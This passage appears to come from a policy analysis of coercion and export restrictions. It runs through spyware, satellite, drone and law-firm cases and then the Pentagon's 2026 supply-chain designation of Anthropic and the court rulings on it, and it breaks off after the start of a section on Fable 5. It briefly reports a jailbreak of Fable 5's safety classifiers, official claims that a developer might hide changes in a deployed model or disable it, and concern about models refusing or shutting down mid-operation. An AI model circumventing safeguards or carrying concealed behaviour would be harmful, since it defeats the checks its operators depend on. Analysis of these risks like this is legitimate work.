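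Both selective and less selective rivals gained. Paragon, another Israeli company, advertised itself as a careful supplier that sold only to democracies, and an American private equity firm bought it at the end of 2024 for at least $500 million. A month later, WhatsApp reported that someone had used Paragon's software against about 90 of its users, including journalists. Intellexa, which was less selective, sold its Predator spyware through companies in several European countries until the United States put it on the Entity List in 2023 and imposed financial sanctions in 2024. The security company Recorded Future saw Predator's activity fall after the sanctions and later recover on new servers.

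Spyware companies are hard to track because they change names and countries easily. In 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced 49 vendors and their owners, subsidiaries and suppliers across 42 countries. It found that some companies repeatedly renamed themselves, and that others set up in several countries at once, partly to get round export rules. Candiru had used at least four other names, but it adopted them all before the American listing, so the motive must have been secrecy or reputation. In 2025 its assets reportedly moved to a new, unlisted company with new owners.

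American investors bought NSO in October 2025. That month, a federal judge reduced the damages NSO owed WhatsApp from about $167 million to $4 million but permanently barred the company from targeting WhatsApp's users. In November, NSO appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman. At the start of 2026, it was still on the Entity List and was trying to enter the American market.

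The listing clearly made NSO's conduct expensive. Nobody can count infections reliably, so it is unknown whether the listing reduced the number of journalists with spyware on their phones. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder than a spyware company to reappear elsewhere under a new name, because it needs chips worth billions of dollars, whereas a small team with a few good exploits can start selling spyware.

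### Satellites without American parts

In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite on board. Engineers from two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate the crash and an earlier launch failure. Congress feared that their advice would improve Chinese missiles, so it moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's much stricter rules for weapons, known as ITAR, starting in March 1999. Manufacturers then needed permission even for many technical discussions with foreign customers. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million over its work in China, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million.

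American manufacturers lost ground soon afterwards. Ryan Zelnio wrote in *The Space Review* in 2006 that their share of the commercial satellite market had averaged 83 percent before 1999 and 50 percent since. Industry figures for manufacturing revenue, which also cover government satellites, show a smaller fall, from a little over 60 percent to a little over 40 percent.

A foreign satellite with even one controlled American part needed American permission to launch from China, so the French company Alcatel Space designed a satellite without any. China launched the first in 2005, and Chinese, Indonesian and European operators bought others. But in 2013 the State Department found that Aeroflex, an American component maker, had wrongly exported controlled electronics, some of which had ended up in these satellites. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty, and Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia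 Space, dropped the product line.

These satellites can't explain much of the American decline. China launched about seven of them between 2005 and 2012, less than 5 percent of a market in which operators worldwide ordered roughly 20 large commercial satellites a year. If the rules caused American manufacturers to lose a large share of the market, it must have been mainly because customers with no plan to launch from China chose European satellites to avoid delays and paperwork.

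American satellite makers lost market share for reasons besides export controls. The telecommunications boom collapsed in 2000 and 2001, just after the export rules changed. The American share had been unusually high in the late 1990s because American companies were building large groups of satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two phone networks that soon went bankrupt. European manufacturers merged into stronger competitors, while Boeing's newest satellite model had a fault in its solar panels. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies estimated that export controls had cost them almost $600 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. They had a reason to exaggerate, since many of them wanted looser rules, but their estimate covers only the sales they attributed to the controls.

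The US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's rules in 2014 but kept the ban on sending them to China. By then, European manufacturers had had fifteen years to win customers.

### Armed drones and a permissive supplier

The drone market is the closest historical test of what happens when a permissive supplier competes with a restrictive one. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal 1987 agreement among governments, members are expected to refuse by default to export anything that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Its founders had missiles in mind, but the limit also covers large drones such as the American Reaper. For years the United States sold armed Reapers to Britain and almost nobody else. Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates wanted armed American drones and didn't get them.

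China isn't a member of the agreement, and its manufacturers offered the Wing Loong and CH series, which look much like American drones, with few conditions on their use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 282 Chinese combat drones delivered to 17 countries in the decade or so to 2022. The United States delivered 12 over the same period, all to Britain and France. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that 11 of the 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019 bought from China.

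Some of those countries would have bought Chinese drones anyway. A Wing Loong cost a few million dollars and a Reaper several times as much, which probably decided the matter for Nigeria. Price doesn't explain the purchases by Saudi Arabia and the Emirates well, since both could afford either drone. The better quality of American drones didn't protect the American position, because buyers who couldn't get them had no reason to consider how much better they were. Iraq struggled to keep its Chinese drones flying, and Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, within a few years of buying them.

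The United States then loosened its own restriction. In July 2020 the Trump administration decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as part of the agreement's less restricted category. Officials cited Chinese competition as one reason. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began reviewing large drones as if they were ordinary military aircraft. Reuters reported that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100.

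Looser rules brought some large orders. India agreed in 2024 to buy 31 drones for about $3.5 billion, and in March 2025 the State Department approved a sale of eight to Qatar for almost $2 billion. But the Emirates, which the United States offered 18 drones for about $3 billion in 2020 as part of a larger package with fighter jets, suspended talks a year later. They objected partly to American limits on how they could operate the aircraft.

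Meanwhile, other countries had taken most of the market. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculated in 2024 that Turkey had made 65 percent of armed drone sales since 2018, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent. These are shares of the number of deals, so the American share by value is higher. Turkey belongs to the missile agreement, but its best-selling drone carries only about 150 kilograms, so it never came under the strict limit. American restraint left room for Chinese drones, but Turkey won its customers with a cheap product that had done well in several wars.

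The United States refused to sell armed drones to these buyers at all, whereas Anthropic offered the Pentagon Claude for everything except two uses. A lead in capability should therefore protect an AI developer more than it protected American drone makers. The closer parallel is the Emirates' decision in 2021 to reject the conditions on the better drone, even though they were rich and could have had it.

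The restriction on drones also came from the American government rather than the manufacturers, and the government could lift it when sales suffered. The case is therefore good evidence of where buyers go, but weak evidence of how long a company would keep to its own principles.

### The orders against law firms

In early 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms that had worked for his opponents or on causes he disliked. The orders restricted the firms' access to government buildings and suspended their lawyers' security clearances. They also put pressure on the firms' clients. The order against Jenner & Block required government contractors to disclose any business with the firm and threatened to cut ties with those that had any, according to JURIST's *US federal court permanently blocks executive order targeting law firm* (2025). Hegseth's declaration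 about Anthropic a year later applied similar secondary pressure.

The law firms were badly exposed to this pressure. Perkins Coie told a federal court that its fifteen largest clients, which supplied almost a quarter of its revenue, all had or wanted government work. In the affordability rule, C was large even though the firm earned little directly from the government.

The orders set no terms for lifting them, but Paul Weiss settled on 20 March 2025 by pledging $40 million in free legal services, and its deal became the model for eight other firms that pledged another $900 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* recounts. None of those eight had received an order. *Ethics & Independence in Trump’s War on Big Law* points out that Trump had targeted only six firms with orders and memoranda, and that only Paul Weiss settled among those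 six. Most of the concessions therefore came from firms trying to avoid a penalty, as Drezner's work on sanctions threats would predict.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey all sued and won. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the president had picked the firm because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed. In WilmerHale's case, the judge concluded that the order was meant to "drive clients away", according to Bloomberg Government's *WilmerHale Wins Quick Ruling Against Trump’s Executive Order*. But the judge rejected WilmerHale's claim that the order placed unconstitutional conditions on federal contracts, an argument that matters to other suppliers.

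Quick court action helped the law firms at least as much as the final rulings did. The order against Jenner came out on 25 March, and a judge temporarily blocked most of it three days later, so contractors had little time to act on it. Anthropic's customers had much longer to worry before any court ruled on the merits, and some left.

#### Did settling pay?

The business results don't clearly favour either choice.

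| | Firms that settled | Targeted firms that didn't settle | Large US firms generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in headcount over six months in 2025 | −4.9% (nine firms) | −2.8% (five firms) | −1.7% (top 100) |
| Revenue growth in 2025 | Nearly 20% at Kirkland & Ellis | Double digits at Jenner & Block | 13.0% (top 100 combined) |

The headcount figures come from Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025), which reports an analysis by the legal journalist David Lat. Much of the apparent loss of lawyers at the nine firms that settled comes from two of them, A&O Shearman and Cadwalader, which shrank by 10 and 11 percent. The other seven shrank by about 3.3 percent on average, close to the figure for the firms that held out. A&O Shearman had merged the year before and was already planning to cut partners. Lat concluded that the deals might be affecting the firms' paths without fundamentally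 changing them.

Revenue is just as ambiguous. Kirkland, which settled, earned $10.556 billion and grew faster than its peers, according to Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out, And Surprise* (2026). LawFuel's *2026 Am Law 100* (2026) puts average growth at 13 percent. Jenner, which sued, had six clients that each paid it more than $20 million in 2025, up from one a few years earlier, according to its leaders in *Jenner and Block sees another double digit growth year in revenue profit* (2026). An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing*, notes that all four firms that sued raised their profits per partner. But average profits per partner at the top 100 firms rose by 14 percent that year, so a rise alone is weak evidence that suing helped.

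Some clients favored law firms that defied the White House. Microsoft moved a case from Simpson Thacher, which had settled, to Jenner, although the court filings give no reason, according to ABA Journal's *Some want to leave law firms with White House agreements*. Best Law Firms' *Trump’s Campaign Against Big Law Isn’t Over* says at least 11 companies reported moving work away from firms that settled, but describes the overall effect on business as muted.

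The firms also chose for themselves whether to settle, so comparing them can't show what effect settling had. Kirkland and Latham earn much of their money from mergers, which need approval from federal regulators. Susman Godfrey does little except litigation, and its clients may like a firm that fights. Each may have made the right choice for its own business.

Settling did not end the pressure on the law firms. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine firms that had settled, along with the four that had sued, over their dealings with Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. Some of the firms that had settled feared receiving an executive order if they resisted, according to a New York Times report quoted in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026). These firms had settled to make a penalty less likely, but could no longer count on that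 protection.

#### The appeal and the firms that kept quiet

The government's strongest argument concerns security clearances, because a president has to be able to decide who sees secrets and judges are badly placed to second-guess him. The Justice Department based its case on the D.C. Circuit's 2024 ruling in *Lee v. Garland* that courts could not review a clearance decision of this kind, The Texas Lawbook reports. At that court's hearing on 14 May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao asked whether precedent left the court any room to disagree. The other two judges asked whether the same power would let a president deny people clearances because of their race, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026).

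Even if the government wins that point, the argument supports only the part of the orders about clearances. A lawyer's access to secrets has nothing to do with whether a contractor may hire the same firm for a patent dispute. Similarly, in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, the department's control over its own systems does not by itself support its claim over contractors' other work.

The Justice Department has seemed unsure how much it wants to defend the executive orders against law firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders* reported that the department moved to drop its appeals on 2 March 2026. It then changed its mind, and the D.C. Circuit let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Observers at the May hearing expected a decision within weeks. In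 June the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, still listed a companion appeal over one lawyer's security clearance as undecided.

Trump issued no further orders against law firms between the first permanent ruling, in May 2025, and the following March, but the earlier orders continued to influence how firms behaved. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* explains that most large firms neither sued nor settled, and many became more careful. Thomas and Scarcella cite a Reuters investigation that found dozens of major firms cutting back free legal work, diversity programmes and lawsuits that might bring them into conflict with the president. The court rulings protected the four firms that won them, but did much less to help clients whom other firms no longer wanted to represent.

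Some of those clients found smaller firms. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that small practices have taken on an outsize share of cases against the administration because they fear retribution less. They have fewer clients with government contracts to lose. An AI user whose supplier gives in to pressure may not have this option, because small developers' models can't match the leading ones as easily as a small law firm can match a large one in court.

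### What recurs across the cases

These five disputes are not a random sample. People still write about them because something visible went wrong, such as a lost market or a security flaw, and a restriction that quietly worked for decades would attract less attention. All five involve the United States, which has more economic power than any other state. Only the law firm dispute might have a proper comparison group, though the firms chose which group to join.

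The cases also differ in who wanted the restriction. Only the encryption companies and the law firms faced a government that wanted them to give up something they or their customers valued. NSO faced pressure to be more careful. The government itself set the restrictions on the satellite and drone makers, so those two histories can't show how a company with its own safety restriction responds to coercion.

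The most common pattern is that a restriction became harder to keep once buyers had another supplier. The United States relaxed its rules on encryption in 2000, on satellites in 2014 and on drones in 2020 and 2025, each time after foreign companies had taken business or plausibly could. The rival products didn't have to be as good. Chinese drones were less reliable than Reapers, and the French satellites turned out to contain some American parts. Commercial lobbying and changes of government also contributed to each decision.

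Easing or removing restrictions seldom undid their effects. Turkey and China kept most of the drone deals after 2020, and websites were still accepting export-grade keys in 2015. Large law firms remained cautious even after judges struck down every order that a firm challenged. Withdrawing pressure may recover only part of what was lost if it has already changed suppliers' habits or buyers' choices. The same could happen to an AI developer that wins in court or gets its contract back.

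## The court record of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Researchers who study sanctions or trade lists can usually see what a government did and how companies reacted, but seldom what the two sides asked of each other beforehand. Anthropic's lawsuits made some of those demands public, in emails, internal memos and sworn statements. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest account in her August 2026 order, and the government disputed few of the facts in it.

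### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department awarded the company its $200 million agreement. Anthropic's terms contained the two contested limits the whole time. Lin found no sign in the government's files that anyone at the department considered the company a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

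In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department said Anthropic would have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Because this applied to every supplier, the department is less likely to have invented the demand to punish Anthropic for its views.

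Amodei discussed the terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, apparently before anyone threatened it, but kept its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing laws weren't written to cover, so a promise to obey the law would protect Americans less than it seemed to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it couldn't accept the two limits.

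Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave an account of the meeting that the government didn't dispute. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He then set the deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and threatened either to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence.

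The threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to keep supplying the department are hard to reconcile. They aren't strictly contradictory, since a department can need a product and distrust its maker. But if the department seriously believed that Anthropic might sabotage its systems, forcing the company to keep supplying them would have been strange. The two threats make more sense as bargaining, because neither would have let Anthropic simply lose a customer.

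On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

### Three measures in five days

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it. The agency that maintains American nuclear weapons also issued stop-work orders.

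Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour after Trump. It told the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would stop a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. Lin called the ban a "secondary boycott".

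The formal designations followed on 3 March, under sections 3252 and 4713, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the contractor ban. Its lawyers argued that Lin should therefore assume Hegseth hadn't meant what he wrote. She refused, because a cabinet secretary had issued the order in unqualified terms and never withdrawn it. She also noted that the department could enforce such a ban without formal penalties, by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

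Contractors got conflicting messages about the ban's scope. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers gave assurances in court that the section 3252 designation covered only projects on which Anthropic was a formal subcontractor and did not affect contractors' other work. But when Lin asked the government in March to accept an injunction against the contractor ban, its lawyer declined and said the department would "take action as needed". A cautious contractor had good reason to give more weight to Hegseth's post than to a lawyer's narrower reading of it.

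### Which losses had happened

Anthropic's officers described the damage in sworn declarations, and other companies and agencies also provided some evidence. Some of the losses had already happened, but the largest figures are Anthropic's forecasts.

| Loss | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies blocked, removed or stopped work with Claude | The agencies' own records | Happened, before the March injunction |
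| A partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration | Anthropic | Happened |
| More than 100 enterprise customers asked about the risks of dealing with Anthropic | Anthropic | The enquiries happened; how many led to lost sales is unknown |
| Defence contractors reviewed their use of Claude, and many looked to end it | Anthropic and trade associations; undisputed | The reviews happened; the number that left is unknown |
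| Companies ended contracts, froze partnerships and faced redesigning products that used Claude | Trade associations | Happened, by their account; no amounts given |
| Revenue from defence contractors and related clients falls by 50 to 100 percent | Anthropic | Forecast |
| Total revenue in 2026 falls by "multiple billions of dollars" | Anthropic | Forecast |

News reports have sometimes presented Anthropic's possible losses as losses it has already suffered. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation "has cost it billions of dollars", but the company's filings in both courts describe losses of that size as a future possibility.

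Anthropic also had a reason to forecast large losses, because to get an injunction it had to show harm that money couldn't later repair. The government submitted no competing estimate, so Lin treated the forecast as unrebutted, but nobody checked it against Anthropic's accounts or questioned its officers about it at a trial. A fall of 50 percent would also leave the company in a very different position from a fall of 100 percent.

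The evidence of actual losses comes mostly from the 27 days before Lin suspended all three measures on 26 March. That is long enough to show that customers hesitated, but not how many would have left for good. The partner that switched models may have been obeying the government, because Trump's order covered the Food and Drug Administration. The enquiries from enterprise customers look more like early overcompliance, since many of those companies probably weren't subject to any of the bans. But a company can ask a supplier for reassurance without leaving. We can't calculate k, the share of exposed business that a targeted developer loses, because we don't know how many customers Anthropic had or how many left.

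The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the following months. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. The injunction did protect Anthropic from the federal ban and the contractor ban, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, so the company grew while one of the two designations remained in force. This suggests that Anthropic could bear exclusion from defence work without the wider bans, although rapid growth elsewhere could have hidden a large loss of business with defence contractors.

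### The department's argument about control

Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, writing that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" over the military. He gave two examples in later declarations. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a company that supplied operational software.

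The second example is weak because Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael didn't identify anything the company had done to stop it. The phone call is a better argument because a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to answer, and a supplier that can refuse permission has some control over what the military does, even if its reasons are good. The call would still have given the department more freedom than a flat prohibition, since Anthropic offered it as a way to make exceptions to its limits.

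Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it can't access a deployed model, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Testing might miss them because nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model works.

The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued for treating Anthropic differently because it didn't trust the company. A buyer can reasonably prefer a supplier that agrees with it about how to use the product, particularly when the buyer can't fully inspect that product. In an April statement carried by the radio station WFMD, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said the military needs "full access" to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems.

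Distrust is enough reason for the department to stop buying Claude. To justify the designation, the department argued that ordinary purchasing decisions wouldn't stop a contractor from building Claude into a military system through a subcontract. Lin answered that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned this risk and that procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. The subcontracting risk is still the department's best reason for going beyond its own contracts, but it doesn't justify going as far as the contractor ban.

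### The California ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government could then defend itself by proving that it would have done the same without those statements.

Government officials had supplied much of the evidence. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government said it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had stayed silent. Lin didn't believe it, partly because the department had worked with the company under the same two limits for about two years, and partly because Michael was still trying to make a deal. He sent Amodei new contract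 language on the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The section 3252 designation failed for other reasons too. Lin read the statute's reference to sabotage by "an adversary" as covering hidden attacks, and found that a supplier doesn't become a potential saboteur by openly insisting on a contract term.

The department had also skipped most of the required procedure. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote it. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees didn't discuss any.

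Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without notice. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's decision nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, the Chinese sensor maker. A hearing might have changed the result for Anthropic, because the company could have explained at the start that it had no way to switch Claude off.

The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against several agencies that had taken no part. Thayer disagreed with the ruling but accepted that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security.

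At the hearing, the judge asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He was reluctant to answer yes or no. If the government could cancel contracts for that reason, a developer that depended on federal contracts would risk losing them whenever it spoke about AI policy.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, describes section 4713 as a rarely used law that the Pentagon chose over ordinary procurement channels.

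When the judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they called Anthropic's possible loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI is, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

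On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The judges disagreed about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind, and that an American company with no ties to them didn't qualify.

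The majority held that the law requires no hostile motive, writing that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains Katsas's reasoning. He took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a developer fits the definition if it controls what its model may do and declines to allow a use the department wants.

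Henderson thought the majority had taken these words out of context. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deceptive means. She argued that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit that the department considers unreasonable would present a certainty of manipulation, whereas the law is about risks. Her objection is serious because software licences routinely restrict what customers may do, so the majority's reading could bring suppliers of all kinds under a law that most people would expect to concern spies and saboteurs.

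The wording of the two statutes partly explains why the courts differed. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary" and ends its list with "subvert", while section 4713 refers to "any person" and ends with "manipulate". A judge could reasonably find that section 4713 covers Anthropic and section 3252 does not. But both statutes include "sabotage" and "maliciously", which supports Henderson's view that the vaguer word at the end should cover only similar conduct. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the legislative history also contradicts the majority's reliance on a dictionary.

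Katsas also accepted the department's practical concern, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters. Training a model to refuse certain requests could cause this. But the concern is a weaker objection to Anthropic's two contract terms, because the company had no technical means to enforce them and dropping them wouldn't have made Claude any less likely to refuse an order.

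On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, and the exclusion remained in force.

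### One timeline, two explanations

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted, although they were looking at nearly the same events. According to the majority opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it a contract. The department kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks broke down. The majority therefore concluded that the department had punished a refusal to accept a contract term, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and that Hegseth's insults were irrelevant. Henderson didn't reach this question because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no authority to act.

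Lin drew the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. The two limits had existed for about two years without trouble, and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's position.

The timing doesn't show which court is right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a final refusal and a public criticism. The ultimatum of 24 February supports the majority, because Hegseth had already threatened to designate the company and had tied the threat to a contract term. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. Both courts may be partly right. Anthropic would probably have lost its defence contracts for the refusal alone, while anger at its public stance might explain why Trump and Hegseth also targeted its business with civilian agencies and private companies. To separate the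 two motives, we would need a case in which a developer refused the same term quietly, and no such case has come to court.

Whatever its motive, the ultimatum was economic coercion, with a demand, a deadline and a penalty. Anthropic kept its two remaining limits even though it expected to lose billions. But it had already conceded most of its other restrictions in ordinary bargaining, so the department apparently got more by being a valuable customer than by threatening to ruin the company.

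Court filings are good evidence of what officials demanded and whether the law allowed it, but they can't show how often developers give in, because quiet concessions leave no comparable record. The same is true of quiet concessions to sanctions threats.

### What a refusal costs after the two rulings

The rulings left some of the government's measures in place and removed others.

| Measure against a developer that refuses a term | Position in late November 2026 |
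|---|---|
| Ending its contracts and buying elsewhere | Lawful, if the department follows the usual rules |
| Excluding it from covered defence work under section 4713 | Upheld by two votes to one; request for rehearing undecided |
| Designating it under section 3252 | Struck down in California |
| Ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products | Struck down in California as retaliation, as applied by the agencies that took part |
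| Banning military contractors from all business with it | Struck down in California; the government conceded that it had no statutory basis |
| Compelling it to supply under the Defense Production Act | Threatened but not used, so neither court ruled on it |

The D.C. Circuit's decision made the smaller loss more likely, and the California decision made the larger loss less likely. The developer in the affordability example earns $0.1 billion a year from the government and $10 billion from other customers within the government's reach, and would lose $0.2 billion a year by dropping its restriction. If $0.1 billion of the $10 billion comes from contractors who use its model on covered defence work, an exclusion that survives in court would also cost the developer $0.2 billion a year.

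If the chance of exclusion is 50 percent, the expected loss is $0.1 billion. The developer should keep its restriction unless frightened customers withdraw another $0.1 billion in business, about 1 percent of its remaining $9.9 billion. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling raises the chance of exclusion to 80 percent, the expected loss from it rises to $0.16 billion, and losing only 0.4 percent of the other business would make refusal too expensive.

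The California ruling reduces the number of customers who leave. If a ban like Hegseth's had driven away 5 percent of that other business, the developer would have lost about $0.5 billion and could not have justified its restriction at either probability. Without the ban, the share that leaves might fall below 0.4 percent, but might not, because the department can still quietly pass over contractors that use the developer's model.

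A developer that refuses also has to consider whether to do so publicly. Lin's finding of retaliation depended largely on Anthropic's public criticism, so a company that refused in private would have a weaker First Amendment claim, though it could still argue that the government had misused a statute or denied it a hearing. Speaking publicly strengthens the First Amendment claim in California but gives officials another reason to be angry. In the D.C. Circuit, it currently gives little protection if the government can point to a contract term that the developer refused.

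The ruling in Washington also changes the government's position in negotiations. Before 2026, an official's threat to give an American AI company a supply-chain designation would have been untested. Now the official can cite a decision upholding one against a developer whose only disputed conduct was openly insisting on limits and arguing for them. A large developer can afford to fight such a threat in two courts at once, as Anthropic did, but a smaller one with most of its revenue in defence work might run out of money before a judge considered the merits, and could reasonably decide to accept the clause.

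## Orders and market bans that pushed developers to add restrictions

Three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for keeping two restrictions, another department forced the company's best models off the market because it thought their safeguards were too weak. Regulators in Europe and Asia had already blocked other chatbots to make developers add protections. In these cases the affordability rule is reversed, and a developer should add a restriction if doing so costs less than the sales it expects to lose by refusing.

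### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was open to the public and ran with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

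Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, or a way round these safeguards, and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another matter, and that they asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

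The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who told Politico, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours." Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said that officials first called to request the withdrawal of Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

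At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

### The legal basis of the letter

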